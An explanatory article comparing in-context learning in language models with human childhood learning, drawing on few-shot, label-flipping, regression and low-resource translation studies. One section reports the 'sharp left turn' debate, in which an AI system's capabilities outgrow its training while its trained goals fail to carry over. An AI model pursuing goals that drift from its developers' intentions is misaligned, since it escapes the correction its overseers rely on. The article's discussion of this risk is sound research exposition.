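# Learning New Skills Within a Context Window Compared With Childhood Learning

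## What learning in a context window is and why it is compared with childhood

In-context learning is when a language model gets better at a task using material in its input, with no change to the model itself. A user can define an invented word, explain the rules of an unfamiliar game or paste in a few worked examples, and the model will often use them correctly right away. Some researchers compare this to the learning a person does over a lifetime, including childhood. How closely the two match matters for predicting how capable AI systems can become without further training, and whether their goals would stay the same as their abilities grew.

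### What a model keeps and what it reads

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. These pieces, called tokens, average about three quarters of an English word. The numbers that determine the function's behaviour are called weights. GPT-3, the OpenAI model introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), has 175 billion of them. A model's weights start out random. In pretraining, the long first phase of training, a program runs the model over an enormous body of text, compares its prediction at each point with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Developers usually add further rounds of training, for instance with rewards for correct answers. After release, ordinary use does not change the weights.

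The context changes as the model is used. It consists of the user's messages, any documents, and the model's own output so far. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, about 1,500 words, and some current models have windows of a million tokens. To write a reply, the model uses the whole context to predict the next token, adds one token, and repeats the process with the longer text. It computes intermediate numbers, called activations, for every token in the context, and these contain anything the model has learned from the context.

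Suppose a user tells a language model that a tebbin is a cup with a hole in its base, that to morl something is to fill it with water and carry it across a room, and that a trevish floor is a wet one. The user then asks what the floor is like after Oona morls a tebbin. A capable model answers that it is trevish. To do this, it has to combine the three definitions with a fact the user never stated, that water runs out through a hole. The definitions come from the context, and the fact about water comes from pretraining. Most in-context learning mixes these two sources, and much of the debate about it is over how much each contributes.

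Now the user closes the conversation, opens a new one and asks the same model what a tebbin is. The model can only guess, because its weights have not changed and the activations from the first conversation no longer exist. If someone saved the transcript, pasting it back restores the ability at once, because the model works everything out again from the text. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's condition to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but cannot form new lasting ones. It describes in-context learning as the only adaptable component of a language model after release. A forum post, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, makes the same comparison and attributes the problem to the lack of any pathway from context to weights.

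The amnesia comparison fits the model on its own better than it fits most products. A deployed system usually also has a harness, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines as the code that wraps around the model and controls how it is called. A harness can save notes from one context and insert them into the next, so a product can appear to remember Oona's tebbin even though the model's weights have not changed.

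### The outer loop and the inner loop

Before GPT-3, developers usually got a language model to perform a new task by fine-tuning it, which meant training its weights further on thousands, sometimes hundreds of thousands, of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues observed that people often need only a short instruction or a couple of examples, and they tested whether a large enough model could perform a new task with as little. They gave GPT-3 an instruction alone ("zero-shot"), an instruction with one demonstration ("one-shot"), or as many demonstrations as would fit in its context window, typically 10 to 100 ("few-shot"). On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, its accuracy was 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The gap between conditions tended to be wider for larger models.

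A trivia quiz is an odd test of learning, though, because seeing the answers to some questions does not supply the answers to others. The demonstrations presumably helped by showing GPT-3 what sort of answer to give. Learning to use invented words is closer to what people ordinarily mean by learning. The team defined a "whatpu" as a small, furry animal, supplied a sample sentence, and then gave GPT-3 five more made-up words with definitions. It wrote a plausible sentence for each, and even inflected the verb "screeg" as "screeghed". This is weak evidence, because there were only five sentences, all from one sitting, and the researchers judged them themselves, although they did not discard any attempts. Demonstrations barely helped on some other tasks, such as deciding whether two sentences use a word in the same sense, where GPT-3 did little better than chance.

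Brown and colleagues describe two nested loops. The outer loop is pretraining, which adjusts the weights over a vast range of text and gives the model a broad set of skills and pattern-recognition abilities. The inner loop runs within a single sequence of text, where the model uses those skills and abilities to adapt to the task or recognise it. They reserve the term "in-context learning" for the inner loop. *When Context Sticks* (2026) still presents the subject this way, with gradient-based training as the outer loop and adaptation without weight updates as the inner loop.

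The phrase "adapt to or recognise" covers two different things. The GPT-3 team could not tell whether the model learned few-shot tasks from scratch or identified tasks it had already learned in training. They supposed that tasks fell on a spectrum between the two. In their view, translation had to come from pretraining, while defining nonsense words or unscrambling letters looked more like learning on the spot. They added that it is also unclear what humans learn from scratch and what they adapt from earlier demonstrations. Later experiments, covered in the next section, have separated task recognition from task learning.

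### Evolution, lifetimes and the risk argument

Natural selection altered the human genome slowly, over many generations, and produced a brain that learns quickly, within one lifetime. *Predictability Shapes Adaptation*, by Griffiths, Chan and colleagues, compares lasting changes in a model's weights to genetic evolution, and in-context learning to plasticity. Plasticity is the capacity of one genotype to express different traits within a lifetime when the environment offers reliable cues.

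People who compare training to evolution usually compare in-context learning to a human lifetime. This matters for AI risk because of an argument Nate Soares made in 2022 in *A central AI alignment problem*. Evolution selected our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the spread of their genes through their own offspring and those of relatives. They ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, which served fitness well enough in their circumstances. Then humans became able to reason about almost anything, and they used that ability to invent condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing. Soares expects that an AI system's abilities will likewise at some point extend far beyond its training, into fields such as bioengineering, but the good behaviour its developers trained into it will not. He calls this the "sharp left turn". He argues that many different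 tasks teach the same lessons about accurate thinking, so training pushes a system strongly towards competence, while nothing pushes its goals as strongly towards the ones its developers wanted.

Quintin Pope replied in 2023, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, that humanity's leap had a specific cause which AI training lacks. In most animals, what an individual learns dies with it, and only the genome carries information forward. Human culture lets people pass on what they learn. Pope assumes two brain updates a second over a generation of 20 years, or about 1.2 billion updates for each step of evolution. On those figures, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than the genome even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn passes into culture. Culture therefore released an enormous reserve of learning that evolution had left unused. AI developers do not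 run billions of steps of inner learning, delete the result and then take one outer step, so Pope sees no comparable reserve in AI. He accepts that progress could speed up sharply in other ways, such as AI systems doing AI research or gathering their own training data.

By these figures, in-context learning is an imperfect analogue of a lifetime's learning. GPT-3 was trained on sequences of at most 2,048 tokens, and even a context of a million tokens is about a thousandth of Pope's 1.2 billion brain updates (tokens and brain updates are different units, so the ratio is only a rough guide). The comparison does hold for deletion, since a model's context disappears at the end of an episode much as an animal's learning disappears at death. On that reading, the counterpart of culture would be whatever one context passes to the next. The strength of the comparison therefore depends heavily on how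 much contexts can hold and pass on, which is an empirical question.

Steven Byrnes, who works on neuroscience and AI safety, rejects the evolution analogy for a different reason. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) breaks the analogy into three claims: that an outer algorithm searches for an inner one, that the outer algorithm does most of the design work, and that the inner algorithm is intelligent by itself after the search ends. Byrnes doubts that all three will hold for artificial general intelligence (AGI). He prefers to compare the genome to the code that engineers write, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training run. Childhood then corresponds to training rather than to in-context learning. His main reason is that human learning keeps changing the learner. What a person works out in the first five minutes on a problem changes the mind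 that tackles the next five, whereas GPT-3 uses the same weights throughout. This contrast is slightly too strong, because the activations do change as the context grows, and the dispute is over how much they can do.

Byrnes returned to the subject in January 2025 with *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. He agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor guide to AI training but keeps some of Soares's worry. He argues that science needs people to generate ideas, select the good ones and keep building on them. An AI system that did all of this unaided would keep encountering situations its designers had never considered, and its motives might not carry over as they had hoped. In his judgement, the public models of the time did not accumulate ideas this way to any significant degree, because outside training they could do so only within a context window, which he considers far more limited than changes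 to weights. Byrnes had made the same point earlier in a comment on Pope's post, also known as *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. There he added that no possible stream of sights and sounds could give a person a deep understanding of chemistry from scratch in ten minutes. This is an intuition for which he offers no measurement.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has taken a middle position. In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him why models need so much training if they are to learn as people do. Amodei called this a genuine puzzle, since models see trillions of tokens and people do not. But models start from random weights, while a human brain starts with its regions already connected to its inputs and outputs. He suggested that pretraining falls between human evolution and human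 learning, and that in-context learning is "something between long-term human learning and short-term human learning". He offered this as a "maybe", and added that some human modes of learning have no counterpart in models. If he is right, no single stage of a model's existence corresponds to childhood.

### Skills and grades of novelty

A skill is the ability to carry out a kind of task to a consistent standard, including on cases the learner has not met before. It is hard to infer from a skill alone how the learner acquired it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills over some range of tasks, after allowing for its initial knowledge, its experience, and how far the tasks depart from that experience. Skill is "merely the output of the process of intelligence". A system with enough prior knowledge or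 practice can be very good at many tasks and still be poor at learning new ones. A model's high score after reading a context is therefore hard to interpret without some account of its prior knowledge and training.

How new the material is also matters. New facts are the easiest to learn, such as the fact that "tebbin" names a cup with a hole in it. The learner already knows about cups and holes, and needs only the label. New combinations of known operations are harder, as when a player learns a card game that puts familiar moves together in an unfamiliar order. New concepts, which the learner cannot yet express in terms it already has, are the hardest. Many young children can recite the numbers to ten before they grasp that the last number in a count tells how many things there are, and defining "how many" for them does not help much, because the definition relies on the idea they lack.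 The border between combinations and concepts is blurred, since a long enough series of combinations may end in something that deserves to count as a concept. Still, the whatpu test concerns new facts and the comment about chemistry concerns new concepts, so success at one is weak evidence about the other.

The last difficulty is choosing whom to compare the model with. A model comes to its context after pretraining, and a child has had no equivalent training. Brown and colleagues note that GPT-3 saw far more text in training than a person sees in a lifetime. One of the five made-up words it was given was "yalubalu", defined as a vegetable that looks like a big pumpkin. Comparing its immediate use of that word with a toddler's slow learning of "dog" would credit the context with abilities that came from pretraining. Comparing pretraining with infancy has the opposite fault, because it leaves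 out what evolution built into the infant. Anyone comparing the two kinds of learning has to specify the human learner, whether an infant, a schoolchild or an adult with a manual. For Oona and the tebbin, the fair match is an adult or a child old enough to know that cups with holes leak, because a one-year-old would have to learn about the cup and the water as well as the word.

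## Recognising a familiar task versus learning a new one

The GPT-3 team left open whether their model learned tasks from its context or only recognised tasks from pretraining. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) examined how much recognition alone could explain. They start from the fact that a document usually keeps to one subject and format. A short biography, for example, often gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict such text well, a model has to infer the kind of document early on.

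A prompt might list "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", and end with "Marie Curie was". Hardly any real document looks like this, but GPT-3 still gives "Polish" the highest probability. On this account, the two examples only indicated that a nationality should come next, and GPT-3 had already learned which names go with which nationalities during pretraining.

### Inference over tasks met in pretraining

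In this theory, the model's prediction is an average over all the tasks it might be facing:

P(answer | examples, question) = Σ P(answer | question, task) × P(task | examples)

The sum runs over the tasks in pretraining. Each term is the probability of the answer under one task, multiplied by that task's posterior, which is its probability given the examples. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the task's prior (how common it was in pretraining) times the probability of the examples under that task.

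Suppose pretraining contained film reviews sorted by whether the critic liked the film and, one ninetieth as often, reviews sorted by whether the film suits children. A user then gives the model examples of the rarer task. Many films would get the same label under both tasks, so each example is only weak evidence of which one the user means. If each example is 1.9 times as probable under the rare task as under the common one, it multiplies the odds in favour of the rare task by 1.9.

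| Examples | Odds of rare to common task | Probability of rare task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 90 | 1% |
| 4 | 13.0 to 90 | 13% |
| 7 | 89.4 to 90 | 49.8% |
| 8 | 169.8 to 90 | 65% |
| 12 | 2,213 to 90 | 96% |

At the eighth example, the rare task becomes more likely than the common one. If the two tasks give opposite answers for a new film, the model's best guess changes at that point. An observer would see accuracy rise with more examples, which looks just like learning, but the model could already do both tasks before the first example.

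If the rare task had a prior of zero, its posterior would stay at zero after any number of examples, because zero times anything is zero. The model would settle on the known task that best fitted the examples.

Xie and colleagues proved that a model which fits its pretraining data exactly will, given enough examples in the prompt, predict as well as possible on the prompted task. The proof assumes that the task belongs to the pretraining family and is distinct enough from the others. It also has to account for the unnatural transitions between examples in a prompt, since "German" is rarely followed by "Mahatma Gandhi" in ordinary text. The evidence within each example must outweigh the confusion these transitions cause, which is easier when the examples are longer.

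They tested the theory on an invented corpus of 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens, generated from five concepts, each a set of rules for which token tends to follow which. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, and accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. It did not rise when the corpus had only one concept or when the tokens followed each other at random. In-context learning also failed on five new concepts that were absent from pretraining, as the zero-prior argument predicts. However, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, even though the order carried no information about the task, so the networks at best roughly approximated the ideal.

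Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, reached a similar conclusion using learning theory. They proved that when pretraining is a mixture of hidden tasks, a model can pick up those tasks from a modest number of examples, which they describe as identifying a task more than learning it. Both proofs assume that the task was in the mixture, so neither could show a model learning a task from outside it.

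### Random, flipped and meaningless labels

If examples only identify a task, wrong labels should do little harm as long as they are still labels of the right kind. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this on six language models, from one with 774 million weights up to GPT-3. They used 26 datasets, with tasks such as judging sentiment and detecting hate speech, and normally gave 16 examples. When they replaced the correct labels with random ones from the same set, most scores fell by 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. (They ran the two largest models on only six of the datasets.)

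Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated corpus lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels directly. The examples therefore helped mainly by showing what the inputs looked like, which labels were possible and how to lay out an answer.

Min and colleagues concluded that the models did not learn new tasks if learning means capturing the relation between inputs and labels in the examples, but that they did if it also includes adapting to the inputs, labels and format. Some results differed from the average, though. On one set of financial phrases, random labels lowered the score of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, by nearly 14 points. Random labels are also a fairly mild test. With two possible labels, about half are correct by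 chance, so they give the model no information about the mapping but do not consistently indicate a different one.

Flipped labels can show whether a model is learning a new task from its examples or recognising a familiar one. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped every label in the examples, so that positive reviews were labelled negative and negative ones positive. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would get 0%. With 16 examples per class, the score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models barely changed their answers. The largest GPT-3 model's score fell only to the level of guessing, which may be why Min and colleagues, who tested no larger models, saw so little dependence on labels.

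Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", whose meanings don't help with the task. Large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost a lot. When deciding whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM was near chance with 8 billion and 62 billion weights and well above it with 540 billion. Further training on tasks phrased as instructions made the smallest PaLM 9.6 points better with nonsense labels. But on flipped labels, none of the instruction-trained versions fell below chance, while ordinary PaLM fell to 31%. The extra training made the models better at using new labels but also more reliant on the labels' usual meanings.

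Even large models rarely stop relying on a familiar mapping completely. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMA and Falcon, two families of openly available models, were usually significantly worse at predicting flipped labels than ordinary ones, even with as many examples as their contexts would hold.

The Bayesian account can still explain success with flipped labels. "Sentiment with the labels swapped" could be a rare task with a small prior, and 32 consistent examples would raise its probability just as eight examples raised that of the children's films. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) argues that adaptation to flipped and nonsense labels is consistent with Bayesian updating. But this explanation can fit almost any success unless someone specifies in advance which tasks have a prior above zero.

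Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, named the two abilities task recognition and task learning, and measured them separately. They defined recognition as whatever a model can do from the inputs and the labels without knowing which label belongs to which input. They isolated recognition by using random labels, and learning by replacing the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols and removing all wording that hinted at the task. They reassigned these replacement labels for each prompt because they had found that even "0" tends to be associated with "negative" in pretraining.

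Across 16 classification datasets and three model families, even the smallest models could recognise familiar tasks. With eight examples, a GPT-3 model of 350 million weights beat chance by about 10 points. Recognition hardly improved with larger models or more examples, whereas task learning improved with both. Given 16 examples with arbitrary labels, the largest GPT-3 and Meta's OPT-66B were as accurate as they were with the correct natural labels. Progress was slower on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

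This is good evidence that large models use the pairing of inputs and labels, but weaker evidence that they learn new tasks. A model that can already sort reviews by sentiment only has to infer that 1 means "positive". Pan and colleagues concede that the mechanism might be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model matches the pattern to concepts from pretraining.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked models' ability to recognise familiar tasks and to learn new ones during pretraining, and found that the two abilities compete. Stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning overall. Two small models, combined adaptively, outperformed a single model with more than twice as many weights.

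### How varied the training tasks must be

It is hard to prove that a given task was absent from a language model's training data, because nobody can list every task in trillions of tokens of text. Several groups have therefore trained small transformers from scratch on problems they could count.

Imagine a shop that sells eight goods at hidden prices. Each receipt shows the quantities in one basket and the total, with a small error. After enough receipts, a customer can work out the prices and predict the total for a new basket. This is linear regression, and the price list is the task. (In the experiments, prices and quantities are random numbers that can be negative.)

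Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on a fixed set of such price lists, with up to 16 receipts in a context, and then tested them on new lists. They compared the results with two ideal methods:

- The averaging method takes every price list from training and weights it by how well it fits the receipts. At their noise level, the weight shrinks about 7.4 times for each extra unit of squared error. This is the Bayesian formula given earlier, and no method can do better on the training lists.
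- Ridge regression solves for the prices directly, with a slight pull towards zero. It is the best method for new lists drawn at random.

With up to about 64 training lists, the transformer behaved like the averaging method, doing very well on lists from training and badly on new ones. With more lists, it began to do better on new ones than averaging could. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 lists. Further training data from the same lists moved the transformer towards averaging below the threshold and towards ridge regression above it. The threshold for a smaller transformer was about 2,900 lists. Adding layers raised the threshold, and a stronger penalty on large weights lowered it.

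A transformer can solve tasks to which its training data gave a prior of zero. It falls short of its training objective in doing so, because averaging over the training lists would have predicted them slightly better. But ridge regression is also a form of Bayesian inference, with a prior spread over every possible price list. The transformer behaved as if it had that wider prior, although it was trained on a finite number of lists. The Bayesian account can still hold if the prior belongs to the trained network, but then the number of tasks in the corpus no longer determines what the network can do.

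The new lists came from the same random process as the training lists, which leaves open whether a model can go beyond the range of its training. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) treated price lists as points on a sphere, using ten goods and 50 receipts. Each transformer was trained only on lists within a certain angle of one pole, then tested over the whole sphere. When the angle was small, the transformer failed outside its training region. Past about 120 degrees, or 135 degrees with noisy totals, it did about equally well everywhere, including next to the opposite pole. An ideal Bayesian learner trained on the same region could at best pick the nearest list inside it.

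In ten dimensions, a cap of 120 degrees covers about 94% of the sphere, so the unseen region was small. The region's small size does not account for the result, because the threshold stayed near 120 degrees in three dimensions, where the cap covers only 75%.

Goddard and colleagues then trained 480 more models, varying both the number of training lists and the angle. With too few lists, the models fitted their training data but did not generalise at all. With many similar lists they generalised only within the trained region, and with many varied lists they generalised everywhere. The paper also reviews results from other groups, whose transformers failed when the inputs changed, when the relation between inputs and outputs changed, or when the test tasks were at right angles to everything in training.

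Training on a greater variety of tasks does not always help. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derived an exact formula for the error of a simplified transformer on the same kind of problem. One term measures the mismatch between the directions in which training tasks vary and those in which test tasks vary. Adding training tasks reduces the error when the mismatch is small but can increase it when the mismatch is large. The same measure also predicted how well full transformers performed.

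In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2026) found that giving extreme tasks a larger share of pretraining made models better at selecting the right task under unfamiliar conditions, but worse at generalising when training data were scarce.

None of this explains why training on a finite set of tasks ever produces a general method, when the ideal solution is to memorise the set. Turnbull and Simon (2026) offered an explanation in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*. They analysed kernel machines, a simpler kind of learner whose internal features stay fixed, and found three phases as training data increased. At first, the machine predicts from the average of the training price lists, whatever the receipts show. Then it estimates the current shop's prices. Finally, its estimates shift towards the nearest price list from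 training, and it performs worse on new shops.

In the middle phase, the machine estimates prices by multiplying the quantities in each basket by that basket's total and adding up the results, so goods that turn up in expensive baskets get high prices. With L receipts and d goods, this recovers about L/(L + d + 1) of the true price list, or 96% for 96 receipts and three goods. The same calculation is the leading part of the memorising solution, and the later parts take much more data to learn. Turnbull and Simon conclude that a model that generalises has not finished memorising.

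Whether a network generalises or memorises depends less on the number of training tasks than on their statistics. Turnbull and Simon trained a network on four price lists for three goods, chosen to average zero and to vary equally in every direction. It did almost perfectly on new lists and still had not memorised the four after a billion training samples. They also trained full transformers on 256 lists. With an ordinary random set, the transformers generalised and later memorised. When the researchers adjusted how often extreme values occurred, to remove the statistical irregularity that networks use first when memorising, the transformers kept generalising throughout training. The theory covers only linear regression, and it is unknown whether the pretraining of a large language model stops in a comparable middle phase, after the model generalises but before it memorises.

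A new price list is also only partly new. The transformer was trained entirely on problems where the total is the sum of each price times its quantity, so it has to find new numbers for a familiar formula. That is closer to learning what a tebbin is than to grasping counting for the first time.

### Evidence from large models

In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, Adrian de Wynter (2025) tested four large models on nine families of formal tasks, in which the right answer follows from precise rules about strings of symbols. The models received between 0 and 100 examples under several styles of prompt, and each made 1.89 million predictions. De Wynter argues that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning. Accuracy rose with the number of examples, and when there were many, the choice of model and the wording of the prompt made little difference.

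The models were much less reliable when test cases differed from the examples, especially when prompted to write out their reasoning. Their accuracy also varied widely between tasks that were formally alike. De Wynter infers that the models picked up regularities in the prompt and often missed the underlying rule. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Uneven results on equivalent tasks are still a warning sign in any model, because a learner that had found the rule should not be so sensitive to how the task presents it.

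In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu and colleagues (2025) found that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training corpus but is not an independent symbolic algorithm, meaning a procedure that would work equally well on any symbols. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account from toy problems to large models, and applies it both to examples in the context and to direct changes to a model's activations.

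### Whether dependence on pretraining rules out learning

All these experiments show that in-context learning depends heavily on pretraining. This dependence does not prove that the model learns nothing new, because every learner needs some prior structure to choose among the endlessly many rules that fit any finite set of examples. A child who can use the word "tebbin" at once has learned something new, but could do so only because the child already knew about cups and holes.

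People also seem to have a fast way of learning that resembles the model's. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2024) reviews evidence that people pick up simple rules quickly but learn tasks without such rules slowly, by trial and error. Neural networks show a similar contrast. In-context learning works better when related examples are grouped together, while training the weights works better when they are shuffled, because a run of similar examples tends to overwrite what the network learned earlier. The nearest human counterpart to in-context learning may therefore be a child who, after years of slower learning, works out the rule of a game in a few minutes.

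This shared dependence does not make the two learners equal, because priors differ in what they allow a learner to learn. Choosing among 64 stored price lists and solving for the prices by ridge regression are both Bayesian inference, but only ridge regression can find a new list. A learner can also learn more by combining what it already knows. Xie and colleagues suggested that a model might handle some unseen concepts by combining familiar content with general operations such as copying or reordering. For example, in clock arithmetic, nine plus five makes two, and a model that can add and subtract needs only to subtract 12 when the sum exceeds 12. This skill would be useful and perhaps new to the model, but it would not require a new operation.

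An experiment to separate composition from learning would have to control the pretraining corpus. Researchers would choose an operation, remove every instance of it from the corpus, and confirm that short combinations of the remaining operations could only approximate it. They would then teach the model the operation through examples in the context. If the model is only composing, its errors should level off at the best approximation the operations it knows allow, just as the ideal Bayesian in the sphere experiment can get no closer than the edge of its region. If it is learning, its errors should keep falling towards those of a model whose pretraining included the operation, and it should be able to use the operation as a step in a different task later in the same context. Repeating the test with shuffled answers would show whether the improvement came from the examples' content.

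None of the experiments above meets all these conditions. Xie and colleagues' test on concepts absent from their invented training corpus comes closest. In-context learning failed in that test, but the model was a four-layer network trained on only five concepts. The regression models succeeded, but on tasks of the same form as those in their training. Any computation can be broken into steps simple enough to be familiar, so even a clear success would show new learning only relative to a stated list of parts and a limit on how many the model may combine. For large models, a looser version of the test uses languages with almost no written text online. Pretraining largely leaves out the vocabulary and grammar of these languages, though it does cover the ideas of a noun, a verb and a word order.

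## Translating an unseen language from a grammar book

Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no written text online. A model has to get nearly everything specific to Kalamang from its context, so translating it is a good test of whether a model can learn from a book. The linguist Eline Visser published the first Kalamang grammar in 2022. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language*, Tanzer, Suzgun, Visser and colleagues (2024) used her materials to build such a test, called MTOB ("Machine Translation from One Book").

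### The Kalamang test

The grammar is about 500 pages long and explains the rules of Kalamang in English, with more than 1,000 example sentences. The benchmark also includes a word list with a few thousand entries and about 400 more Kalamang sentences with English translations.

The examples in the grammar come with glosses, the word-by-word analyses that linguists write between a sentence and its translation. One example is "bal se sor=at na ma se nan=i koyet", which means "The dog ate the fish, after he ate." Its gloss shows that "bal" is "dog", "sor" is "fish" and "na" is "consume", and that the ending "=at" marks the fish as the thing eaten.

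The test has 50 sentences in each direction. Tanzer and colleagues scored the translations with chrF, which counts the short runs of characters that a translation shares with a reference translation. If P is the share of the translation's runs that also occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's runs that also occur in the translation, then

chrF = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

Suppose the reference is "leaks" and a model writes "leaked". "Leaked" has four runs of three characters (lea, eak, ake, ked), two of which occur in "leaks", so P is 0.5. "Leaks" has three runs, two of which occur in "leaked", so R is 0.67. The score is 62.5. The full measure averages over runs of one to six characters. A translation with the right stem and the wrong ending can therefore score quite well, and a good paraphrase can score badly.

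Among the early models, Anthropic's Claude 2 did best when its context held the word list, the sentence pairs and about 100,000 tokens of the grammar. The top scores were 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had learned Kalamang from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had a context window of a million tokens, enough for the whole book. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports that it scored 59.1 when translating into Kalamang, two points above the human. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) describes the same model as falling short of the human, perhaps because it refers to a different translation direction or measure. A two-point lead means little on so few sentences in any case. When Shaw and colleagues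 tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on Kalamang with the grammar and the sentence pairs, it scored 58.2, with a standard deviation of 3 points.

### Which parts of the book helped

These scores do not show what the models learned from the book. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, separated the book's example sentences and translated words from its explanations, and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model than Gemini 1.5 Pro. They combined the two test sets into one set of 100 sentences and scored the translations with chrF++, which also counts matching words and word pairs, so their figures are not comparable with those above.

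| Material in the context | Length in words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's examples | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The book's sentences with glosses | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five similar sentences for each word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |
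| The book's sentences, word list and 400 more pairs | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more pairs | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book, but they produced about 85% of the gain that the whole book did for translation into Kalamang, and they worked slightly better than the whole book for translation into English. About 800 words of well-chosen sentences also worked better than all 500 pages for translation into Kalamang.

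For translation into Kalamang, the whole book still scored slightly higher than its examples alone, which Aycock and colleagues attribute to vocabulary. A longer prompt tends to contain more of the words in the test sentences, and the share of those words present in the prompt had a correlation of 0.93 with the score. They conclude that the explanations gave no significant advantage beyond the extra words they contained. This is persuasive evidence that most of the score came from vocabulary. It is weaker evidence that the model learned no grammar from the explanations, because overlap scores depend so heavily on finding the right words that a modest improvement in grammar would be hard to detect.

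For translation into Kalamang, ordinary training on the book's sentence pairs worked about as well as giving a model the whole book. Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned NLLB, a Meta translation model with 1.3 billion weights, on those pairs, which took an hour on a single graphics processor. NLLB then scored 34.2 into Kalamang, level with Gemini given the whole book, but 28.6 into English, where Gemini scored 34.4.

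They found much the same in Nepali and Guarani, two languages already in the models' pretraining data. Translating into Guarani, Gemini scored lower with a whole grammar (22.2) than with only the grammar's examples (25.8) or no materials (26.6). *Back to School* (2024) extended the test to 16 languages, using GPT-4 Turbo. Shaw and colleagues report that in all but three cases, the model did better with only a dictionary and sentence pairs than when it also had the full grammar.

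Grammatical information did help with some tasks other than translation. Gemini had to pick the genuine Kalamang sentence over a copy with its words swapped or shuffled and, in a separate task, write the gloss for a sentence. On both tasks, the best prompt combined the book's examples with a list of the general features of Kalamang and English, such as whether each has articles and where the verb goes. The list briefly explained each feature and ran to about 68,000 words, nearly as long as the book's explanations. Adding the book's explanations to its examples didn't help in either task. In the glossing task, the model got 46.1% of word parts right with the feature list and examples, 45.4% with the examples alone, 40.1% with the whole book and 21.0% with the explanations alone. The 0.7-point gain from adding the feature list to the examples is tiny for a test set of 447 words.

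Aycock and colleagues also criticise the human baseline. The learner could learn more Kalamang from the test sentences while working through them. For the Gemini study, Google asked the same person, who was not fluent, to rate both the model's translations and their own. The test sentences were also short and easy, and Visser wrote her grammar to describe Kalamang for linguists, not to teach it.

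### Manchu and Kanuri

Later studies of other languages mostly agree about the value of examples and add evidence about what else helps. Manchu, an official language of China's Qing dynasty, is now critically endangered. Pei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, had GPT-4o translate 337 Manchu sentences into English, adding one kind of help at a time. Its chrF score was 21.9 with no help and 32.7 with dictionary entries for each word. Ten similar example sentences raised it to 33.7, and excerpts from a grammar then raised it only to 33.8. Asking the model to analyse the grammar step by step lowered the score slightly, often because the analysis contained mistakes.

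The grammar book may have added less because it came after the dictionary. Pei and colleagues' dictionary already explained the suffixes, which carry much of Manchu's grammar.

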